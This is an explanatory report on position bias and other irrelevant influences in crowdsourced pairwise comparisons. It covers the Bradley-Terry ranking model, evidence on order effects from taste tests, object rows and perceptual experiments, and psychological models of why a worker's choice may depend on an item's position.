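# Position bias and other irrelevant influences in crowdsourced pairwise comparisons, and their effect on rankings

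## How does a ranking come out of crowdsourced pairwise comparisons?

A pairwise comparison shows a person two items and asks which has more of some quality, such as which photograph is sharper or which text is harder to read. Researchers and companies collect thousands of these answers from crowdworkers, people who do small jobs through an online marketplace and are usually paid per task. A statistical model then turns the answers into a single ranked list. The procedure assumes that a worker's choice depends only on the two items, but the choice can also depend on things irrelevant to the right answer, such as which item is on the left. The effect of an item's position is called position bias, and it can carry over from the individual answers into the ranking.

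### What the worker sees

*IMDB-WIKI-SbS* (Pavlichenko and Ustalov, 2021) describes a typical task, run on the crowdsourcing marketplace Toloka. Workers saw two cropped photographs of faces and clicked a left or right button to choose the person who looked older. The researchers left out a "no answer" button, partly because careless workers might have overused it. Each page combined three ordinary tasks with one control task, in which the two people were more than 20 years apart, and workers who failed the control tasks lost access to the job. A page took 23 seconds on average, or about six seconds per comparison. Within six hours, 4,091 workers compared 250,249 pairs drawn from 9,150 photographs.

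The person who orders the comparisons decides much of how they are set up. In its tutorial for image comparisons, last updated in March 2023, Toloka asks that person to upload a file with one column for the left image and one for the right, so whoever prepares the file determines which image appears on which side, deliberately or not. Toloka suggests 10 to 20 tasks per page for simple tasks, and the default is three answers per pair.

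Search companies regularly use crowdsourced pairwise comparisons. In *Aggregation of pairwise comparisons with reduction of biases* (2019), Bugakova, Fedorova and their colleagues at the search company Yandex showed crowdworkers two pages of results for the same query and asked which page had the more relevant documents. Workers also often compare texts. For *Identifying Terms and Conditions Important to Consumers using Crowdsourcing* (2021), workers compared statements from the small print of online services, and the researchers used the votes to rank the statements.

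Developers of AI systems rely on such comparisons too. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes a website of the same name where a visitor types a question, reads answers from two anonymous AI models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site uses the votes to rank the models on a public leaderboard. The voters are volunteers, so findings about paid crowdworkers may not apply to them.

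### Why comparisons are often preferred to grades

When people grade items one at a time instead of comparing them, they use different standards. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of labelling internet comments as toxic or not. Every rater has a personal threshold, so two raters who perceive a comment the same way may still label it differently. In a comparison, raters judge the comment against a second item instead of a threshold. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons for a similar reason, since they saw little hope of getting a large and changing public to apply one grading scheme.

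*Here or There* (Carterette, Bennett and colleagues, 2008) compared pairwise preferences with grades for web search. Six Microsoft employees with experience in judging web pages worked through 51 queries. When one judge preferred one page of a pair, another judge agreed about 76% of the time. When the researchers instead derived the preference from grades on a five-point scale, breaking ties with a coin toss, agreement fell to about 66%. This result depends on the coin toss, because grades would have produced higher agreement than comparisons if the judges had agreed on more than 80% of the equally graded pairs. Comparisons were also faster, with a median of 2.87 seconds against 6.33 for a grade. This was partly because judges had already seen some of the pages, but even when a page was new to the judge, a comparison took only 3.89 seconds.

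More recent work also mostly finds higher agreement with comparisons than with ratings. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had the same experts rate and compare the same Chinese paintings. Agreement among the experts was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings, where 1 means that all experts produce the same ranking. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 51 lawyers legal documents that an AI model had written at three intended levels of quality. The ranking from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with 0.150 for the ranking from a detailed marking scheme. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes per comparison and 4.73 minutes per marking.

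Pairwise comparison is less certain to save time than to increase agreement. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight participants agreed more when comparing captions than when rating them, but they were not clearly faster, probably because a comparison involves twice as much reading.

Comparisons also seem to be more stable over time. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, examined 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes on AI models that had not changed. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

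One drawback of pairwise comparisons is that they rank paintings without showing whether even the best is any good, so Zhao and colleagues needed ratings to tie their ranking to a five-point scale. Another is that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of items. The 9,150 face photographs form almost 42 million pairs, and the workers saw about 0.6% of them. However, Narimanzadeh and colleagues found that far fewer pairs are enough, because with randomly chosen pairs, the number needed for a given accuracy grows only a little faster than the number of items. A third drawback is that, unlike showing one item at a time, showing two side by side means that an item's position on the left or right can affect the worker's choice.

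### From answers to scores

Because most pairs never reach a worker, the ranking has to draw on indirect evidence. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A probably beats C. The standard tool for this is the Bradley-Terry model. As Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, recount, Ernst Zermelo introduced it in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised it in 1952. The model gives every item i a score s_i, a number that stands for its quality. The chance that item i beats item j is

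P(i beats j) = f(s_i − s_j), with f(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If the two scores are equal, the chance of winning is one half. A lead of 1 raises it to 0.73 and a lead of 2 to 0.88, but no lead makes a win certain. The chance depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 5 to every score doesn't change it. Analysts therefore usually fix the scale by making the scores sum to zero.

In the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two items' scores, s_i − s_j, is the log-odds that i beats j. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Log-odds of 0 mean an even contest, 0.693 means two wins for every loss, and 1.386 means four. This scale is convenient for studying bias because a researcher can express an outside influence on the choice as an amount added to the score difference.

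Analysts find the scores by maximum likelihood. They start with trial scores and use the model to calculate the probability of each answer the workers gave. Multiplying these probabilities gives the likelihood of all the answers together. A computer then adjusts the scores to maximize this likelihood. Sorting the items by their final scores gives the ranking.

Suppose that workers compare three photographs for sharpness, with these results:

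| Pair | Wins | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 4 to 2 | 2 | 0.693 |
| B against C | 4 to 2 | 2 | 0.693 |
| A against C | 4 to 1 | 4 | 1.386 |

The scores 0.693 for A, 0 for B and −0.693 for C reproduce all three rows, because the gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. Sorting the items by score gives the ranking A, B, C.

Real answers are seldom this consistent. If one worker had decided differently, A would have beaten C by only 3 to 2. The direct comparison would then put A barely ahead of C, while the comparisons with B would still put A far ahead, and no set of scores could match both. Maximum likelihood gives compromise scores of about 0.39, 0 and −0.39. With these scores, the model predicts 3.6 wins for A over B, where the workers gave 4, and 3.4 wins for A over C, where they gave 3. Both totals are 7. In every maximum-likelihood Bradley-Terry fit,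 each item's predicted total of wins equals its actual total.

The three photographs stay in the same order after the change, but the gaps between their scores shrink by almost half. The calculation uses only the win counts, so the effect on the scores is the same whether the worker who changed the result found C sharper or simply clicked the left photograph, which happened to be C.

The method works only if the comparisons link all the items. Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013) explain in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* that if no item in one group ever loses to an item in another, the likelihood keeps rising as the groups' scores move apart, so there is no best set of scores. They fix this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item, and giving these comparisons a small weight. Pavlichenko and Ustalov ran into the problem with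 their photographs. On the full set, the Bradley-Terry ranking scored 0.859 on a measure of how well the top of the list matches the true ages, compared with 0.490 for a random order. Within single age groups, where the comparisons no longer linked all the photographs, it did worse than a random order in four of the six groups. They also point out that people of similar age are harder to tell apart.

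Scores cannot represent a cycle in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The basic Bradley-Terry model also gives every worker's answer the same weight, even if the worker never looked at the items. Analysts still use it widely, and *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects the different lines of reasoning that lead to it. The older Thurstone model replaces f with a function based on the normal distribution and tends to give very similar results.

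### Error, taste and bias

Workers who see the same pair often disagree, partly because some answers are slips or guesses. These random errors don't consistently favour either item, so they make the scores less precise without biasing them, and collecting more answers reduces their effect.

Other disagreements reflect real differences of taste. As Bugakova and colleagues remark, a document that most users prefer may suit a minority less well, and the people in that minority are neither careless nor dishonest. The Bradley-Terry model can represent these differences, since a chance of 0.7 can mean that seven people in ten prefer the first item. Correcting such answers would be a mistake, because they are part of what the ranking should measure.

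Unlike random error, bias pushes answers in a consistent direction for a reason unrelated to the question, so collecting more answers makes the result more precise without correcting it. Position bias is the tendency to choose an item because of where, or in which order, it appears. If workers compare two identical photographs and click the left one 55% of the time, a photograph that is always on the left may by luck get anywhere between about 45% and 65% of 100 answers. After 10,000 answers its share will be very close to 55%, and it will look reliably better than the other photograph.

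A single click on the left item can't show position bias, since the better item may have been there. Totals over many comparisons are a little more informative. Pavlichenko and Ustalov shuffled their pairs before showing them to workers, who chose the left face 125,302 times and the right face 124,947 times. These totals rule out a strong common lean to one side in this task, but individual workers could still have had opposite leans that cancelled out.

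### Features that can change places

Irrelevant influences on a choice are of two kinds, and the kind determines what anyone can do about them. A position feature, such as being on the left, belongs to a place on the screen, so the person who sets the task can move it from one item to the other. An item feature stays with the item wherever it appears.

Bugakova and colleagues give an example of an item feature. They had workers on Toloka, which was a Yandex product, compare Google's first page of results with Yandex's fifth page for the same query, a comparison Google should win. The screen did not name the search engines, but some workers could recognise them by the background, fonts or spacing between results. Toloka workers tended to favour Yandex.

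Suppose that being on the left adds 0.3 to the log-odds that an item is chosen. When the two pages switch sides, the advantage passes to the other page, so an analyst who has answers from both arrangements can separate the effect of position from the difference in quality. Now suppose that the familiar Yandex design adds 0.3. The Yandex page has this advantage on either side, and the answers look exactly as they would if its score were 0.3 higher and its design had no effect. Swapping the pages therefore can't separate the effect of design from quality, and a ranking model meant to do so, such as the factorBT model of Bugakova and colleagues, needs information from another source.

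It can even be unclear whether a feature of an item is irrelevant. In the study by Yang and colleagues, the better legal documents were usually also longer. Rearranging the screen does not change a document's length, so the researchers had the AI model write new versions of the weaker documents to reverse which one in each pair was longer, then brought lawyers back for 300 more comparisons. They estimate that about 66% of the lawyers' above-chance preference for the better documents was associated with length. The estimate assumes that extra length helps a good document as much as a lack of it hurts. The researchers decline to call all of this association a bias, because a careful legal analysis may need the extra pages.

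## Do people favour the first or left-hand item when they compare two things?

Sometimes they do. In many experiments outside crowdsourcing, people chose the first of two items more often than chance would explain. In others they chose the second more often, and in some the order made no clear difference. Most of the evidence comes from experiments with products that people tried one after the other, or with rows of three or more objects, so only part of it applies to two items side by side on a screen.

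### The article behind the claim

Bugakova and colleagues state that the position of items on the screen is known to affect answers to pairwise comparisons, and they cite Day's 1969 article "Position bias in paired product tests" as support. That article is about food, and the "position" in its title is a food's place in the order of tasting, not its place on the screen. *Eliminating order effects in association tasks*, a paper on the website of the market-research company Ipsos, also lists Day's article among reports of order effects in pairwise comparisons.

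*Effect of product branding, age and sex of rater* (Hunt, 1993), a doctoral dissertation on taste tests, describes Day's experiments on order bias. Day first compared all 15 possible pairs of six experimental foods and found no order bias. Day suspected that this was because the foods in each pair differed so much, and that order matters mainly when people can hardly tell two products apart. To check this, Day ran two more tests with 85 people each. In one, the products differed obviously in texture and flavour, and order had no effect. In the other, both samples were the same product, and more people favoured one position, but not by enough to rule out chance.

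By this account, Day's article offers little support for the claim that position affects comparisons. It is also weak evidence against the claim, because the two follow-up tests were small. When 85 people choose between identical samples, about 62% must pick the same position for the result to be significant on a standard test. A test of that size would miss a real bias of 60% more than half the time.

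### Taste tests and other product tests

Market researchers usually balance the order in which people taste two products, so that half start with product A and half with product B. This also lets them measure order bias. Suppose that 70% of people prefer A and order has no effect. Then 70% of those who start with A choose their first sample, and so do 30% of those who start with B, so 50% of all tasters choose the first sample. This share is 50% however good A is, so a clearly different share means that order influenced the choices.

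Hunt, who worked in advertising research, had access to an unusually large commercial study from 1989, in which 8,000 people at ten American shopping malls compared chewing gums. Each person chewed one gum for 12 minutes, drank a glass of mineral water, waited six minutes and then chewed another for 12 minutes. When asked which gum they liked better overall, 60.8% chose the first. If the two gums were equally good, this corresponds to an advantage for the first of about 0.44 on the log-odds scale of the Bradley-Terry model. A gum that scored 0.44 lower than its rival would therefore be chosen about half the time if people chewed it first.

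The participants also answered 15 questions about specific qualities, and the size of the bias depended on the question. The first gum got 64.1% of the choices for better aroma and 60.4% for longer-lasting taste, but only 54.0% for being softer and 53.8% for being sweeter. The bias reversed on the question of which gum stuck more to the teeth, where the first gum got only 44.5% of the choices. Nearly half of the participants expressed no preference on this question, but more than 4,000 answers remained.

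Hunt noticed that the bias was largest for qualities that people want more of, such as lasting taste, rather than softness or sweetness, which a gum can easily have too much of. The reversal fits this pattern, because sticking to teeth is a fault. If people had just tended to answer "the first one", they would have named the first gum here as well. It seems more likely that they had come to like the first gum better and judged its qualities accordingly. We can't tell from this study, however, because everyone answered the question about overall preference first, and Hunt acknowledges that this answer probably influenced some of the later ones.

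Women favoured the first gum more than men did, giving it 62.6% of their overall choices compared with 58.1% for men. Hunt had expected women to show less bias, because they do better on some tests of taste and smell. Age made no significant difference to the overall choice.

Some earlier product tests also suggest that people favour the item they try first. According to Hunt, Berdy (1969) combined six taste tests of cakes and breakfast cereal and found that two-thirds of people chose the product they tried first. In a test of two kinds of matzo bread, Greenberg (1963) found no overall winner, but each kind won among the people who had tasted it first.

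A much larger collection of tests gives a different impression. Penny and colleagues (1972) went through 463 product tests and counted how often the first or the second product came out ahead by at least two percentage points. Hunt reports their figures for food and for all products, and subtraction gives the figures for everything else:

| Products | Tests | First ahead | No difference | Second ahead |
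|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 247 | 60 | 72 | 115 |
| Household products and toiletries | 216 | 85 | 81 | 50 |
| All | 463 | 145 | 153 | 165 |

The food tests leaned towards the second product and the others towards the first, so together the tests split almost evenly.

Two points is a small lead. In a test with 200 people and no order bias, one position would lead by at least that much about five times out of six by chance. Penny and colleagues did not report how many people took part in each test, so a single result from their collection is weak evidence of order bias. The overall pattern is stronger evidence, because by chance the first and second products should lead equally often. If the tests were independent, a split as uneven as 115 to 60 would be very unlikely. The first product won in Hunt's and Berdy's studies, but this collection contradicts the idea that it generally wins when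 people compare food.

How researchers ask the question can also matter. In a test Greenberg reported in 1958, 516 female factory workers wore one kind of stocking until it wore out, and then another kind. They rated the first kind more favourably on most qualities, but showed no order bias when Greenberg asked which they would rather buy.

### Close comparisons and quick choices

An experiment with whiskey gives better support to Day's suspicion that order matters most between similar products. Mitchell (1956), as summarised by Hunt, tested four pairs of samples, ranging from identical to very different. Overall, people favoured the first sample, and this tendency grew as the samples became more alike. It was not significant for the most different pair but was highly significant for the identical pair.

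This doesn't necessarily mean that similarity makes people more biased. In the Bradley-Terry model, an advantage of fixed size changes more choices when the items are close. Suppose coming first always adds 0.44 to the log-odds of being chosen. If the two products are equally good, people choose the first 60.8% of the time. If one product's score is 2 points higher, most people choose that product in either order, and in a balanced test the first product gets only about 54.7% of the choices. A small study could easily miss an effect of that size, which may partly explain why Day found no effect with products that differed widely.

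In another of Mitchell's experiments, half of the tasters drank an extra whiskey before the two test samples. Those tasters showed no order bias, while the rest favoured the first sample. Crowdworkers make almost every comparison straight after another one, so if the result applied to them, it would suggest a smaller bias after the first task. But it may not apply to comparisons of photographs, which leave no aftertaste.

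Brand names reduced the bias among Hunt's gum chewers. Half of them received unwrapped gum with a code number, and 63.4% of this group preferred the first gum, compared with 58.2% of the half who saw the brand. Hunt suggests that knowing the brand may have helped people make sense of what they tasted, or may have given them something other than taste to base their choice on. If the second explanation is right, the brand replaced some of the influence of order, and the answers were not necessarily any closer to what people thought of the gum itself.

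Haste may strengthen the preference for the first item. In *First Is Best*, Carney and Banaji (2012) approached 207 people at a Boston train station and quickly laid two similar pieces of bubble gum on a clipboard, one after the other. They balanced which brand came first and which side it lay on. Of the people who had to choose within about a second, 62% took the piece laid down first, compared with 51% of those told to think about it.

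Carney and Banaji conclude that people favour the first item when they choose automatically, and that deliberation can override this. The difference between the two groups is only weak evidence for that, because a gap of 11 points between groups of this size would turn up about one time in nine even if haste made no difference. Two further experiments used a reaction-time test that measures how readily people associate something with words such as "better". One involved salespeople and teams, and the other involved two convicted criminals whom participants considered for parole. In both, people associated whoever they saw first more readily with the favourable words. But Carney and Banaji found no significant effect of order when they asked people directly for a preference, which is the kind of answer a crowdsourced ranking uses.

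Changes to the procedure can also reverse the direction of the bias. Hunt describes two experiments in which people judged short tones. Allan (1984) found that listeners tended to call the first of two tones the longer one. Jamieson and Petrusic (1976) found a bias towards the second tone, which reversed when the pause between the tones was longer and disappeared when listeners were told how well they were doing. In *Human–AI collaboration*, people chose which of two AI agents they preferred. They were more likely to pick the first agent if they filled in a questionnaire about the agents before choosing, and the second if they filled it in afterwards.

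### Rows of three or more objects

In all of these experiments the items appeared or were tasted one after the other. Experiments on position in space often use a row of objects instead. The best known is probably one by Nisbett and Wilson from 1977. People shown four identical pairs of stockings tended to prefer the pair on the far right, according to Pailhès and Kuhn (2020), in *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*. Because the pairs were identical, this is a strong demonstration that position can influence a choice, but it is poor evidence for a general preference for the left.

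Pailhès and Kuhn tested a trick that magicians use to steer people towards a particular card. The experimenter asked each participant to push forward one of four face-down cards laid in a row between them. Of the 100 participants, 55% pushed the third card from their left, compared with the roughly 25% expected if position didn't matter. Among those who used their right hand, fewer pushed this card when the experimenter told them to choose a card before pushing it. The people who pushed the third card underestimated how many others would do the same, and felt as free in their choice as everyone else. Asking people whether position influenced them is therefore unlikely to reveal the bias.

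The third of four cards is one of the two in the middle, and many other experiments have found a preference for the middle of a row. In a 2015 review, Bar-Hillel argued that people prefer middle items because they are often the easiest to reach, physically or mentally. Rodway, Schepman and Thoma (2016) reply in *Reachability Does Not Explain the Middle Preference* that people also prefer the middle when reach hardly matters. In one experiment, people favoured the middle of three pens in a case only six inches wide. In another, people saw nine products on a screen in three rows of three, and were 60% more likely to choose the product in the centre than similar products elsewhere.

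Rodway and colleagues think that people expect the best item to be in the middle. If so, the preference should disappear when all of the items are bad. They reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people chose one of three faces or paintings:

| Items | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good faces or paintings | 26 | 44 | 27 |
| Bad faces or paintings | 23 | 28 | 45 |

The middle lost its advantage among the bad items, which is hard to explain by reach alone. But an expectation that the best item is in the middle does not explain why people then favoured the item on the right. Rodway and colleagues mention experiments that could help decide between the explanations, such as having people say their choice aloud instead of reaching for it, or testing left-handed people.

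People don't always favour the middle item, even when all the items are acceptable. Hübner (2022), in *Position biases in sequential location selection*, notes that diners favour dishes at the beginning or end of a menu, mainly when the menu is a vertical list. Witnesses picking a suspect from a line-up avoid the ends, and so do people guessing the answer to a multiple-choice question. Hübner reports Bar-Hillel's explanation that people go through a menu item by item, even though they can see all of it, so the first and last dishes stand out. In a line-up or a test, someone else has decided where the right answer goes, and people look for it in the middle because that seems a better hiding place.

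Hübner's own experiments used no objects. In the first, 83 people clicked on a random spot in an empty square on a computer screen, ten times in a row. Their dots clustered around the centre, along the diagonals and along the horizontal and vertical midlines, though less so when the earlier dots stayed visible. People evidently favour some places on a screen even when there is nothing to choose between, but clicking in an empty square is very different from choosing between two photographs with a button under each.

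### Choices among identical tones

A group's overall tendency is weak evidence about its individual members, and many choices from each person are more useful for studying individuals. Amitay, Guiraud and colleagues (2013) collected such data in *Human Decision Making Based on Variations in Internal Noise*. On every trial, they played three identical tones in a row and asked listeners which one was different. Each listener answered 800 times, and the analysis covers 17 listeners.

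In a study by Amitay and colleagues, listeners chose the first tone 37.65% of the time, the second 33.75% and the third 28.60%. Counting only choices of the first or third tone, the first gets about 57%. Fifteen of the 17 listeners preferred particular positions, but individuals varied considerably, so the group average understates how much position influenced some of them. The researchers marked some answers as correct at random, but this feedback didn't explain the preferences.

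The experiment can't show whether order in time or position in space was responsible. Three cartoon characters on a screen opened their mouths in turn, from left to right, as the tones played, so the first tone always came from the left-hand character. Listeners answered with three buttons under the fingers of the right hand.

Position can also influence answers in a way that a count of left and right choices doesn't reveal. Twelve of the 17 listeners switched between answers more often than chance would predict. A crowdworker who did the same when comparing two items would click left and right about equally often, so the totals would look unbiased even if the worker had paid little attention to the items.

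### What applies to two items on a screen

The results of taste tests are more relevant to comparisons of sound recordings or videos than to comparisons of photographs, because people take in recordings and videos one after the other, as they do food. Someone who tastes two products has to remember the first while judging the second, and the first can change how the second tastes. Crowdworkers can look back and forth between two photographs. When they compare photographs or texts, the left item comes first only for workers who start on the left.

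The preference for the middle can't apply to pairs, because a pair has no middle item. In the rows of objects, people showed no consistent preference between left and right. They chose the left and right items about equally often when the faces and paintings were good, but chose the right one almost twice as often as the left when they were bad. We can't predict from these numbers what people would do without the middle item, since those who chose it would have to choose left or right, but the numbers give no reason to expect that people generally favour the left. Reaching for a card also differs from moving a mouse between two buttons, so a result that depends on the hand may not hold on a screen.

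People in some research on preferences for the left choose between arrangements of items rather than between the items themselves. In *A leftward bias for the arrangement of consumer items*, people preferred arrangements with the more attractive of two products on the left. This doesn't mean that they would have chosen the product on the left over the one on the right.

Results for crowdworkers are mixed too. *False Discovery Rate Control and Statistical Quality Assessment of Annotators* (2016) lists workers with a position bias. All of those listed for one set of images favoured the left, but two of the six listed for a task about the difficulty of texts favoured the right. In Pavlichenko and Ustalov's comparison of faces, workers clicked left and right almost equally often.

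It is therefore risky to assume that the bias in a new task will favour the left or the first item. When people judge two items of similar quality one after the other, a group may choose the first as much as 60 to 65% of the time, as in Hunt's gum test, but it may also favour the second or neither. Position bias matters most for near-ties, since a clear difference in quality usually outweighs it. The bias may be larger when people hurry or when they have no other basis for choosing, although the evidence on haste is limited. The product tests do not establish a reliable direction or a typical size for the bias when two items are side by side, so researchers have to measure both in the task itself.

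## Why would an item's position change the choice?

Several processes can make people favour one side. Some matter only when a worker can hardly tell the two items apart, while others also affect pairs in which one item is plainly better. The cause of a position bias therefore determines which answers it distorts. Two processes can also push the same person towards opposite sides, which may help explain why experiments disagree about the direction of the bias.

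### Guessing when undecided

If the screen offers only two buttons, people who can't tell which item is better still have to click one. *The Indecision Model of Psychophysical Performance in Dual-Presentation Tasks* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2017) describes such choices with a model from psychophysics, the study of how physical differences relate to what people perceive. The model applies to items shown one after the other or side by side.

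When two items appear side by side, each makes an impression of a certain strength, such as how sharp a photograph looks. This strength varies randomly from one viewing to the next, following a normal distribution with a variance of 1. The worker's judgement depends on the perceived difference D, which is the strength of the right item's impression minus that of the left item's. D has a variance of 2 because the two impressions are independent. Its mean is the real difference in quality, which is 0 if the items are equally good.

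Two boundaries divide the possible values of D. The worker judges the left item to be better if D is below the lower boundary, and the right item to be better if D is above the upper boundary. Between the boundaries, the worker is undecided. If there are only two buttons, an undecided worker guesses, and these guesses may favour one side.

Suppose that the boundaries are at −0.5 and 0.5 and the items are equally good. D falls below −0.5 in about 36% of comparisons, above 0.5 in another 36%, and between the boundaries in the other 28%. If the worker guesses left 80% of the time, the left item gets the first 36% plus four-fifths of the 28%, or about 58% of all choices. The same habit has less effect when the right item is better:

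| Lead of the right item | Undecided | Left choices with even guesses | Left choices with 80% left guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27.6% | 50.0% | 58.3% |
| 1 | 21.7% | 25.3% | 31.8% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 2.3% | 3.2% |

When one item leads by 2, the habit adds only about 3 percentage points to the left item's share, compared with 8 points when the items are equal. The effect is smaller because the worker is rarely undecided, though still just as likely to guess left when they are. The habit therefore affects close pairs most, as Mitchell found with whiskey and Day suspected for food.

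A fixed bonus for the left item on the log-odds scale produces the same pattern as lopsided guessing, and the two explanations are hard to tell apart. In this example, lopsided guessing adds 0.34 to the log-odds of a left choice when the items are equal, and between 0.32 and 0.38 as long as neither item leads by more than 1, so for close pairs it is almost identical to a fixed bonus.

### Bias without guessing

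The two boundaries can lie at different distances from zero. Suppose both move up by 0.3, to −0.2 and 0.8, so that the left item needs a perceived lead of only 0.2 to be judged better and the right item needs 0.8. When the items are equally good, the worker now judges the left one better in 44% of comparisons and the right one in 29%, and is undecided in the other 27%. Even if the guesses split evenly, the left item again gets 58% of the choices. A worker who is never undecided, with a single boundary at 0.3 between left and right choices, also chooses the left item 58% of the time.

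Clicks alone hardly distinguish this last worker from the one who guesses left 80% of the time. However much the items differ in quality, the two workers' shares of left choices differ by at most about one percentage point, so it would take thousands of answers to tell the two processes apart.

Allowing an "undecided" answer makes it possible to tell the two workers apart. When the items are equally good, the worker with lopsided guesses would choose left and right 36% of the time each and answer "undecided" otherwise. The worker with boundaries at −0.2 and 0.8 would still choose left more often than right, by 44% to 29%. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana tested this with 2,000 simulated sets of 880 answers. They could estimate the boundaries reasonably well when the simulated people could answer "undecided", but very poorly when the simulated people had to guess.

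Their reanalysis of an older experiment with two observers shows how forced guesses can mislead researchers. The observers compared the lengths of vertical and horizontal lines, and a line's orientation is known to affect how long it looks. When the observers had only two possible answers, the model fitted the data almost as well under the false assumption that orientation made no difference. When the same observers could also say that they were undecided, the model fitted the data very badly under that assumption.

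Another way to separate the causes is to change what the buttons mean. Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner (2019), in *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making*, showed people a nearly level striped patch for a tenth of a second. Participants imagined a spot to the right of the patch in some trials and to the left in others, and pressed a key to say whether the patch pointed up or down relative to that spot. A patch that looks tilted clockwise points down towards the right but up towards the left. People who misperceive level patches as tilted therefore switch keys when the imagined spot changes sides, while people who prefer the "up" key keep pressing it.

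Of the 32 participants, 30 had a bias in what they saw and 15 had a bias in how they responded. In the first of the two experiments, the perceptual bias was on average about three times as large as the response bias. These figures don't apply to pairwise comparisons because the participants judged only one patch at a time. As Linares and colleagues point out, if both patches in a pair look tilted in the same direction, the error doesn't affect which looks more tilted. A perceptual bias can therefore cause a position bias only if it differs between the two sides.

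The study is more informative about the form of the response bias. In 18 of the 19 sets of answers with such a bias, a single shifted boundary did better than the indecision model on a measure that penalises extra parameters. The indecision model has two more parameters and can produce almost the same answers, so this result favours the simpler description but doesn't show that nobody guessed. Assuming that people sometimes pressed a favourite key regardless of what they saw didn't help either. But the participants were in a laboratory, and crowdworkers who click to save time may well press a favourite key in this way.

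### Biases that differ from person to person

If boundaries and guessing habits vary between individuals, a group can include many biased people and still show no bias on average. Lebovich, Kaplan and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and robustness of idiosyncratic choice bias*, found this among 183 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing marketplace. They showed the workers a vertical line crossed by a short one and asked whether the upper or lower part was longer. In 40 of the 240 trials, the crossing was in the middle, so neither answer was right.

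In these trials, 39% of the workers chose "up" significantly more often than chance would explain, and 30% chose "down" significantly more often. The average share of "up" answers was 53%, not clearly different from half. The biases also affected answers about lines that crossed off-centre. On a graph of "up" answers against the position of the crossing, a biased worker's whole curve moved sideways, as it would if the boundary had shifted.

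The biases were also stable. The correlation between the two sessions was 0.93 for the 32 workers retested after eight months, and still 0.67 for another 29 retested after 22 months. By contrast, a bias that the researchers created by rewarding one answer in the impossible trials had lost half its strength after a month, according to *Rooted in Choice*, an account of the study by one of its authors. This suggests that recent experience of being right or wrong did not cause the workers' original biases.

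The researchers suspect that the biases come from chance differences in how each person's brain is wired. In *Idiosyncratic choice bias naturally emerges from intrinsic stochasticity in neuronal dynamics*, Lebovich, Darshan and colleagues simulated networks of nerve cells in which both answers had statistically identical support, and the random details of the wiring were enough to make a network favour one answer. The workers' biases were stable, which fits this explanation, but habits from much earlier in life could be just as stable. Nobody has compared the wiring of workers who prefer "up" with that of workers who prefer "down".

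The study also can't show whether a worker saw the upper part as longer or just preferred to answer "up". *Rewarding animals based on their subjective percepts* explains that this is a general problem, because biased perception and biased decisions both move the curve sideways. Researchers need a second condition in which the two kinds of bias have different effects, such as the moving reference point in the experiment with striped patches.

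### What people look at first and longest

So far this report has treated a worker's judgement as a single comparison of two impressions. In practice, people look back and forth between the items, and looking at an item may itself make them more likely to choose it. The attentional drift-diffusion model describes how this could happen. It treats a decision as a running tally that starts at 0 and changes continuously as the person looks at the items. The person chooses the left item when the tally reaches 1 and the right item when it reaches −1.

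Tavares, Perona and Rangel (2017), in *The Attentional Drift Diffusion Model of Simple Perceptual Decision-Making*, tested the model with 25 people who saw two tilted lines side by side and chose the one whose tilt was closer to a line they had memorised. The quality q of each line was its closeness to the target, on a scale from 0 to 3. For every hundredth of a second, the model changes the tally by

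d × (q_left − θ × q_right) + noise, while the person looks left, and

d × (θ × q_left − q_right) + noise, while the person looks right.

Here d sets the speed of the decision, and θ is the weight of the item that the person isn't looking at. If θ is 1, both items count fully wherever the person looks. The researchers' best estimate was 0.36, so the other item counted about a third as much as the one being looked at.

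If two lines both have quality 2, then with the estimated d of 0.0041, each hundredth of a second spent looking at the left line raises the tally by about 0.005, and the same time on the right line lowers it by as much. Looking at the left line for 0.3 seconds longer therefore moves the tally about 0.16 towards the left choice. This effect is modest, since random noise typically moves the tally by about 0.63 over a second.

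If the left line has quality 1 and the right line has quality 3, looking at the left barely moves the tally, while looking at the right moves it quickly towards the right choice. Attention therefore matters less when one item is clearly better. It should also matter more between two good items than between two bad ones, because θ discounts a larger number. Lopsided guessing would not produce this difference between good and bad pairs.

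Position can affect the choice in this way only if people look at one side first or longer. In this experiment they looked left first 65% of the time, yet they chose the left line only about 52% of the time when the lines were equally good. People also tended to choose the line they had looked at last, which may be one reason the left line's advantage was so small. Someone who starts on the left and looks at each line once finishes on the right.

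To test whether looking at a line makes people more likely to choose it, Tavares and colleagues ran a second experiment with 20 people in which they influenced how long each line was in view. In every trial the computer secretly favoured one line. It showed that line about half a second before the other, and removed both once the person had looked at the favoured line for at least 0.8 seconds and the other for at least 0.2. When the lines were equally good, people chose the left one 14 percentage points more often when it was favoured than when the right one was, which means they chose the favoured line about 57% of the time.

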